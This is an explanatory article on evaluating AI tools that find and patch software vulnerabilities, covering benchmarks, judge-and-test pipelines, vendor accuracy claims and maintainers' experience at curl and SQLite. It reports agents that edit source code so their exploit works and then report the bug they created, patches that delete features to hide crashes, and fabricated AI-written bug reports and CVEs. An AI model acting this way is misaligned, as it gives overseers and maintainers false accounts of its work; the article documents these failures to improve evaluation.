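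Whoever runs the test also has to protect it from the agent. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) warns that agents sometimes edit a program's source code to make their exploit work, then report the bug they created. Cloudflare therefore runs each proof against an unmodified copy of the program. *P2Patch* (2026), a repair system, records each result as "reproduced", "blocked" or "inconclusive", because a timeout or a failed build would otherwise look like a successful repair.

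Even a clean test result may show only that the patch blocks one input. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) measured the difference between blocking an input and fixing the bug, using 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked each patch against the original crash, the project's existing tests, and the new tests that the maintainers had added with their own fix.

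| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, the newest model tested, 33 of the 101 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. The existing tests caught few of the problems, probably because they weren't written with these bugs in mind.

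One of the bugs was in range(), a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. The program crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. A cautious patch could reject every pair with a non-text endpoint, which would stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a number paired with a digit written as text, and the maintainers' new test checks that it still does.

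Le and colleagues say that results on the maintainers' tests improved much more slowly than the crash results. In their own figures, however, the maintainers' test results rose by more percentage points, 17 compared with 12 for the crash results. The crash test is still a poor guide to the remaining work, because Opus 4.7 has less than 10% left to gain on it and almost 40% left to gain on the maintainers' tests.

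The scores depend on the set-up. When Sonnet 4.0 received instructions for building and testing the C and C++ projects, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, but its pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. The set contained 25 bugs, so the second increase is two patches. In a separate trial, an agent with web access looked up the official fix and passed every test.

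### How PatchBench checks a repair

Maintainers don't write tests for every case. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates many more inputs automatically. It starts from the input that caused the original crash and spends ten minutes producing variations that follow nearly the same path through the program, then another ten minutes exploring more widely. Some of these inputs crash the vulnerable program, and others are harmless.

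An AI patch must stop all the crashes. On the harmless inputs, it must cause no new memory errors and produce the same output as a reference patch that the researchers checked by hand. It must also pass every project test that the reference patch passes.

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked the original crash in 97.2% of the 213 tasks. It stopped all the variations in 81.7%, and did so while preserving the program's behaviour in only 59.2%. Testing only the original crash made the average success rate across 11 agents look 1.83 times as high as it was. It also distorted the ranking. OpenHands blocked more of the original crashes with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash (96.2% against 77.9%), but solved fewer of the tasks (42.3% against 44.1%).

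Many of the failed patches added a check where the program crashed but didn't fix the cause, which was elsewhere in the code. One patch for nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, removed the crash by deleting the whole feature that contained it. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose bugs whose cause was outside the functions listed in the crash report, so the 59.2% probably understates how well agents repair typical bugs.

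The success rate may also be slightly too high for these tasks. When the researchers reviewed patches by hand, they found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause in place. Counting these as failures would lower the rate to about 55%. The comparison of outputs seems to have rejected few correct patches, since all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check were wrong.

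A company repairing a new vulnerability can't use the full method, because it has no correct patch to compare with. It can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but then a repair that rightly changes the program's output may look like a mistake.

### Tests and answer keys can be wrong

A failed test can also mean that the test is at fault. Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly repaired Fiber, a web framework, and improved one of its tests. The maintainers had changed the same test, so the evaluation software couldn't add their version and recorded the repair as a failure. Conflicts like this affected about 32% of cases in one full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

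*Decided or Open?* (2026) lists other causes, including broken builds and flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably. Some programs in the archives it examines have two recorded runs, one that passed and one that failed to compile.

Comparing patches with the official fix instead of running tests would reject even more good patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches had different code from the developers' patches. Maintainers' tests can also reject good patches, though less often, if they require one particular design. Le and colleagues therefore suggest treating the pass rate on these tests as a lower bound on patch quality, although incomplete tests can also let bad patches through.

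Benchmarks for finding vulnerabilities have answer keys too. EVMBench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In March, the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of it and found at least four vulnerabilities labeled "high severity" that attackers couldn't exploit.

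One entry described an attack that would drain deposits by making a subtraction go below zero and wrap around to a huge number. But the contract used a version of Solidity that cancels the transaction when this happens, so running the attack against the contract would have exposed the mistake. Another entry did include a demonstration, but it only checked an outdated balance halfway through the attack. If the attacker had tried to withdraw too much, the contract would have cancelled everything at the end.

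Models lose marks for correctly dismissing these four findings and gain marks for reporting them. The four errors make up 3.3% of the benchmark, enough to change the order of closely ranked models. The true share may be higher because OpenZeppelin reviewed only a subset, chosen to reduce the chance that models had seen the answers in training. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, but it gives technical reasons that other experts can check. The answer key in the FLAWED study similarly contained a faulty kernel fix.

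### What execution cannot settle

Some claims are much easier to test than others.

| Claim | Possible test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This input corrupts memory | Run it with a tool that detects memory errors | Whether an attacker could do harm with it |
| An outsider can read private data | Retrieve a planted secret | Whether the developers intended the access |
| This patch fixes the flaw | Try the exploit, its variations and normal inputs | Other routes to the flaw, and behaviour nobody tested |
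| The design is unsafe | Try to break a rule that someone has written down | Whether the rule is right |
| The flaw is critical | Test parts of the claim, such as whether the attack works without a login | How much damage it would do in a particular organisation |
| The code has no vulnerabilities | No finite set of tests is enough | Inputs and attacks that nobody tried |

A test can show that a payment system lets one employee both request and approve a transfer, but someone has to decide that it shouldn't, because the system may be working as its developers programmed it. Severity also depends on facts outside the code, such as whether the company uses the vulnerable feature. Anthropic notes that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, and that a complete exploit is needed to show that an attacker could use it to cause harm.

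A failed exploit proves even less, because the tester may have missed a flaw that exists. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ATOBench* with a deliberately vulnerable online shop. When an AI agent broke in through an SQL injection, their software replaced the shop's reply with "invalid email or password". The flaw was still there, and a differently encoded request would have revealed it. The agents took a median of 14 more actions, but none of the five models recovered enough evidence to report the flaw properly.

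How much a failure should lower a team's confidence depends on how often the tester succeeds with real flaws. If a finding has a probability *b* of being real and the tester can exploit a share *e* of real flaws, the probability after a failed attempt is

*b* × (1 − *e*) / (1 − *b* × *e*).

In the worked example, a finding that the judge has accepted has a 32% chance of being real. If the tester can exploit 80% of real flaws, a failed attempt lowers this chance to about 9%. If it can exploit only 30%, the chance is still 25% after a failed attempt. On real software, nobody knows this share, *e*, exactly, and it probably varies with the type of flaw.

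### Letting the judge sort and a test decide

Building an exploit takes more work than getting a judge's opinion, so many teams use a judge to decide which findings to test. Suppose exploit attempts in the worked example confirm 80% of real findings and, because of loopholes in the checks, 1% of false ones. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the test's errors, the designs compare as follows.

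| Design | Exploit attempts | Real findings reported | False findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | 45 | 95 |
| Test every finding | 1,000 | 40 | about 10 |
| Test what the judge accepts | 140 | 36 | about 1 |
| As above, with people checking what the test didn't confirm | 140 | 45 | about 1 |

Testing only the accepted findings saves 860 attempts and raises precision from 81% to 97%, but loses four more real flaws than testing everything. In the last design, people also check about 103 unconfirmed findings, which recovers nine flaws if they make no mistakes. This takes 26 hours, compared with 35 for checking all 140 findings, so the tests save only about nine hours here. They also give maintainers 36 working demonstrations.

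Cloudflare's system is close to the third design. One set of agents looks for flaws and builds proofs, ordinary code checks that the cited files exist, and another agent tries to disprove each finding. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof as fake, although its published counts include a category for plausible findings that people still need to reproduce. Cloudflare does not state a miss rate, and repeated runs keep finding new bugs.

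Cloudflare then uses a different model, which reads configuration files and internal documents, to assess what the proof can't show, such as whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable code in the live system. Of the 13,841 findings in the combined system, which include some from another scanner, Cloudflare set aside 1,154 as low-risk or filed against the wrong component. For repairs, it requires a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards, and a person must still approve the change.

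Team Atlanta had several agents write patches for the same vulnerability, used automated tests to remove the ones that failed, and then had a model choose among the rest. The tests alone weren't enough, since even the best single set-up produced wrong patches that passed them about 20% of the time. On the vulnerabilities where at least one wrong patch had passed the tests, the model's choices were correct at least as often as the best single agent's, and usually more often. The model could compare different solutions to the same problem, and a patch that fixed the cause often looked simpler than one that worked around the crash.

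Three candidates were usually enough, and adding more didn't reliably help. If all three are wrong, however, the judge can't find a good patch.

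## What deployed tools and maintainers report

Once a pipeline is in daily use, the developers and maintainers who receive its findings also review them. Their responses are evidence of how it performs on real queues of findings, which benchmarks can only imitate. But they respond only to the findings they see, and most published figures come from companies that sell the tool or built it for their own use.

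### Semgrep's 96% agreement

Semgrep, which makes the static analyser of the same name, sells an AI assistant that decides whether an alert is likely to be real. Semgrep's *How we built an AppSec AI that security researchers agree with* (2025) reports 96% agreement between the assistant and the company's own researchers. That figure is the assistant's sensitivity. It covers only the findings the researchers had labelled real, so an assistant that accepted every finding would score 100%. On the findings they had labelled false alarms, the assistant agreed 41% of the time, which is a false-positive rate of 59%.

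The researchers had labelled more than 2,000 findings. An earlier version of the assistant agreed with them on 91% of the real findings, 25% of the false alarms and about 55% of all findings, which is possible only if about 45% of the findings were real. For every 1,000 findings with that mix, the later version's results would look like this:

| | Assistant: real | Assistant: false alarm | Total |
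|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: real | 432 | 18 | 450 |
| Researchers: false alarm | 325 | 225 | 550 |
| Total | 757 | 243 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement is about 66%, kappa is 0.35, and 57% of the accepted findings are real. Semgrep also used scores on these findings to choose the model and refine the prompts, so part of the improvement from 91% to 96% may be luck.

The assistant can still be a useful filter, depending on how many findings are real and whether people would otherwise review them. In this queue, it saves about 12 checks, or three hours at 15 minutes per check, for each real flaw it dismisses. That saving doesn't justify missing a flaw if people would otherwise have read every finding. If only 5% of the findings were real, the same error rates would save about 195 checks, or 49 hours, for each missed flaw. Semgrep argues that the usual alternative is no review, because some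 customers have backlogs of hundreds of thousands of findings. Dismissed findings stay in the backlog, where a security engineer can still look at them.

Before the researchers labelled anything, Semgrep relied on user feedback, which suggested more than 90% agreement. The first proper test showed 55%. Users had to type a command to leave feedback, and the company suspected that people who got a bad result didn't bother.

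### Counts with most of the findings left out

In *AI-supported vulnerability triage with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent*, GitHub describes an agent that reviews alerts from the analyser CodeQL. Many of the alerts concern workflows, the automated jobs that GitHub runs for a project. These alerts are often false because only the project's maintainers can start the workflow, or because they have switched it off. Such protections take too many forms for a fixed rule to recognise, but a person can spot them quickly.

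The agent works through each alert in small steps. It records what can start the job and what permissions the job has, with file names and line numbers, and then checks for the usual causes of false alarms. If the alert passes these checks, the agent writes a report for a person to verify. It doesn't run code or build exploits. GitHub's researchers found about 30 real vulnerabilities in a few months with this method, mostly using Claude Sonnet 3.5.

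Finding thirty real vulnerabilities is a good result for a simple set-up and an old model, but GitHub does not say how many alerts there were or how many reports people rejected. Precision would be 75% if there were 40 reports, but 7.5% if there were 400. For one group of JavaScript alerts, the agent also files the alerts it dismisses, labelled "FP" and with reasons, so someone could audit those dismissals.

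*Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) reports a rate below 25% for the security company Xint's tool. The rate is the share of tested findings for which Xint's researchers could not build a working demonstration. A scan of the encryption library OpenSSL produced 411 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers tested the 17 that the tool had rated critical, and the rate excludes the other 394. They confirmed 14 of the 17, which gives a false positive rate of 18%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 43%.

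Leano acknowledges that the false alarm rate may be higher or lower among less severe findings, but argues that attackers and defenders both care most about the worst ones. That is reasonable for a customer who will read only the top of the list. The measured rate for the worst findings may be too high, because the researchers usually spent only 15 to 20 minutes trying to exploit each one.

### 1Password's additional stage

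1Password, the company behind the FLAWED study of AI patches, uses a model-based reviewer called SAGE on its own code. 1Password's *Scaling security reviews AI powered pipeline* explains that a model wrote SAGE's rules from 8,343 comments by the company's security engineers on past code changes. One stage of SAGE looks for possible flaws, a second generates arguments against each one, and a third selects which to report.

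The engineers can mark each reported finding with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Barker (2026) reports in *Scaling security reviews at 1Password* that about two-thirds of these reactions were negative. This figure excludes findings that nobody reacted to.

The company then reviewed every rejected finding to find out what had gone wrong. In about a third of them, the issue SAGE flagged was real, but code in another file already protected against it. For example, a new function might look up an item without checking the user's permission, but every route to it passes through a permission check first. SAGE had a summary of the surrounding code but could not open the other file to see whether the check ran first.

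1Password added a fourth stage, the Prover, an agent that can search and read the whole codebase but cannot change it. It examines every finding that the third stage accepts. Several rules limit its power to dismiss a real flaw:

- It must cite actual code as evidence and choose a reason from a short list, such as "already protected".
- If it cannot do both, SAGE reports the finding as usual. Engineers call this "failing open".
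- It may dismiss a real but negligible risk only by pointing to code that shows the risk is negligible.
- SAGE keeps a record of every dismissed finding.

These rules guard well against uncertain answers from the Prover, but less well against confident wrong ones. For example, the Prover may cite a permission check that exists but doesn't cover every route to a function. False notes about safety checks misled models most in the *Trusting the Tool* experiment, although the Prover can at least read the code it cites.

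In its first month, the Prover dismissed nearly nine in ten of the findings it examined, and gave "already protected" as the reason for nearly six in ten of those dismissals. If a third of the findings were real, as engineers' earlier reactions might suggest, it must have dismissed more than half of the real ones, even if every finding it kept was real. The one-third and nine-in-ten figures may not be comparable, because the engineers reacted to only some findings and the company extended SAGE to many more code changes about ten days into the month.

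Barker asks whether SAGE had learned which findings matter or had only learned to report less. 1Password could not tell from reactions, because people never see dismissed findings and so can't object to them. It therefore tested the Prover separately, and the Prover automatically fails that test if it dismisses a real flaw as negligible.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

SAGE's findings go to colleagues who know the code and are paid to read them, whereas open-source maintainers are often volunteers who get reports from strangers. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once.

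GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried a different approach in a pilot of MDASH, a system of AI agents that Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) had introduced in May. GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes how the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings in six open-source projects to 99 private reports. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives the stages:

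1. Microsoft's security model scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.
2. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that the problems were real and worked out a fix for each. This took about two days per project on average.
4. The maintainers received the 99 reports with the suggested fixes.

By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. A maintainer who changes the code has probably accepted that something was wrong, so 55 is a reasonable minimum for the number of real problems. The other 44 reports may be waiting for a fix, or the maintainers may have rejected some.

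None of these numbers measures the model's precision. The 99 reports are less than 5% of the at least 2,000 findings, but the rest included duplicates as well as false alarms. The high quality of the reports is also due in large part to the seven researchers, so it isn't evidence that the model could have selected the same reports on its own.

The benefit to maintainers is clearer. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. At that pace, reading 2,000 raw findings would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours, compared with 50 to 100 for the 99 reports. A Netty maintainer told the companies that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time.

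### Claude's findings and severity ratings

Anthropic runs a much larger programme, in which Claude models search open-source software for vulnerabilities. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates proposed by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
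| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms reproduced each issue they reviewed and confirmed 94.2%. The confirmation rate has been fairly steady. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives 90.8% for the first 1,900 reviews, completed by late May.

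But the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to findings that seem serious. If only half of the other 31,590 candidates were real, 57% of all the candidates would be real. Of the reports that maintainers received, 63% had not gone through the outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that the unreviewed reports may include false alarms.

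Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also counts bugs as "real" if someone had already reported them or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix them, perhaps because no attacker could normally reach the code. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its own earlier ones. The company considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings, though a slow one.

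In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier criticised an earlier status report because almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and Anthropic had released few details. The dashboard now includes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. When the details become public, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding. The fingerprint doesn't show that an unpublished finding is real.

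Anthropic has also compared Claude's severity ratings with those of experts. In an early comparison of 198 reports, relayed in WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos Preview system card findings*, the experts chose the same level as the model 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* gives a larger comparison, covering 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 1,587 were real and rated 1,094 as high or critical.

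Even among the real findings, the reviewers kept only 69% in the top two levels, so exact agreement was at most 69%, well below 89%. One likely reason is that the second set contains only findings the model rated highly, so it includes ratings that were too high but leaves out those that were too low. A dangerous flaw that Claude rated as minor would not be in this comparison, and it would probably wait longer for human review.

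The Apache Software Foundation supports hundreds of open-source projects and has run AI scans across them. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes sorting the reports by what a maintainer should deal with first, given how people deploy the software, rather than relying on severity labels alone.

### From invented reports to correct ones at curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. The slides from his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe two very different problems with AI-written reports.

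The early reports were written politely and confidently, but they were false. One cited a function that didn't exist and described a made-up crash, with made-up output from a debugging tool. Maintainers had to work out many times a day that a report like this was made up. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled them.

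Large numbers of reports later returned, but few were invented. They were well written and technically correct, and some included working demonstrations of the bug. In his slides, Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. A report may correctly identify a bug but wrongly claim that an attacker could use it. Several people also run the same tools and submit the same finding.

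It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ending the rewards, which removed a reason to send in nonsense, and how much came from better models. Better models probably account for much of it, because ending the rewards would not by itself have led people to start sending so many correct reports.

Stenberg tracks the share of reports that are invented, the share that are bugs but not vulnerabilities, and the share that are confirmed vulnerabilities. Separating these matters because the same reports can produce very different success rates. If 10 of 100 reports are invented, 70 describe ordinary bugs and 20 describe vulnerabilities, a tool's developer could truthfully say that 90% of its findings were real, while the maintainers would confirm 20% as vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* makes a similar distinction for one set of findings, which included three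 false positives, one ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability.

Better reports can also take longer to handle. It is easy to check whether a function named in a report exists, but Stenberg estimates that assessing a serious report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the maintainers confirm the problem. The slides quote Contrast Security on a scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

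### Invented vulnerabilities in the official catalogue

Maintainers can reject reports sent to them, but in July 2026 someone bypassed the maintainers of the database engine SQLite and put invented vulnerabilities directly into the CVE catalogue. The software company JFrog investigated, and Berger (2026) concluded in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that 54 of 55 advisories from one GitHub account were fabricated. The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

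JFrog's researchers examined six of the SQLite entries. They compared each claim with the source code of the version it named, built that version from the official code, and ran the supplied attack with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks caused a memory error. One entry attributed its flaw to a function that the developers added years later, and another cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines. This is strong evidence that the six flaws don't exist. The evidence that AI wrote the entries is weaker, because it rests partly on an AI-text detector.

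The entries got in because no step required anyone to reproduce the bug. MITRE, which runs the catalogue, accepts submissions through a public form and does little to verify who sent them. The US government's National Vulnerability Database then copies the entries and adds details such as a severity score. Its staff used to check entries by hand, but they largely stopped in February 2024, when there were too many submissions. The database rated several of the invented flaws as critical, the US cybersecurity agency CISA agreed, and the software company Red Hat at first gave one the maximum score of 10.

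Each organisation seems to have relied on the one before it, so their agreement added almost no evidence. Security scanners that use the database could then have raised alerts about the invented flaws in other companies' software. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that AI agents that repair code automatically are the most likely to be fooled, since they might try to patch a function that doesn't exist.

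A model was also among the first to spot the problem. According to a post on the *SQLite User Forum* (2026), the Linux company SUSE ran many of the entries through Claude, which flagged them as fabricated. A model that can open the code can easily check whether a named function exists in a given version, and that check would have been enough here.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, noted that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch the same week the entries appeared. If that included the one real bug, MITRE also rejected a correct entry. The forum post advised readers to assume that any new SQLite entry was probably fake. This was sensible that week but would be a risky habit, because SQLite's developers had spent the preceding months fixing a rush of genuine bugs found with AI, according to the blogger Vivian Voss.

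### Why missed flaws rarely show up

A false alarm leaves evidence when a developer marks the finding as wrong, a maintainer closes the report, or a researcher discovers that the reported function doesn't exist. Nobody can respond to a missed flaw in these ways, because it produces no report.

The worked example shows how little one can learn from the responses. Suppose two judges each accept 45 real findings and 95 false ones, but their queues contain different numbers of real flaws.

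| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings accepted | 45 | 45 |
| False findings accepted | 95 | 95 |
| Real flaws rejected | 5 | 45 |
| Precision | 32% | 32% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |

The maintainers receive 140 reports from each judge and reject 95 from each. Any figures they published would be the same for both judges, although the second judge dismissed nine times as many real flaws. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which occurs when only patients who test positive get the follow-up examination that would settle the diagnosis.

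Feedback can make a tool worse. If a team makes its judge stricter after every complaint, the reports become fewer and better, and the complaints stop. The complaints would also stop if the judge were dismissing more and more real flaws, so the team would need other evidence to notice.

SAGE collects the comments that 1Password's engineers leave on lines it didn't flag, which may point to flaws it missed. But engineers who trust the tool may read those lines less carefully and leave fewer comments, even if it misses just as many flaws.

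A team that keeps its rejected findings can also compare them with vulnerabilities that other people report later. Suppose outsiders report 20 real flaws in code that the pipeline had already scanned. If the judge rejected eight of them and the other 12 were never proposed, the judge needs improvement, but the tool that proposes findings needs more. Without the stored rejections, the team would know only that the pipeline had missed 20 flaws.

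This comparison will probably miss the hardest flaws, which outsiders may not find either. It is also slow, because years can pass before anyone reports a flaw. Many people now run the same AI tools, as the duplicate reports to curl show, so if one team's judge dismisses a flaw, the others' judges may dismiss it too.
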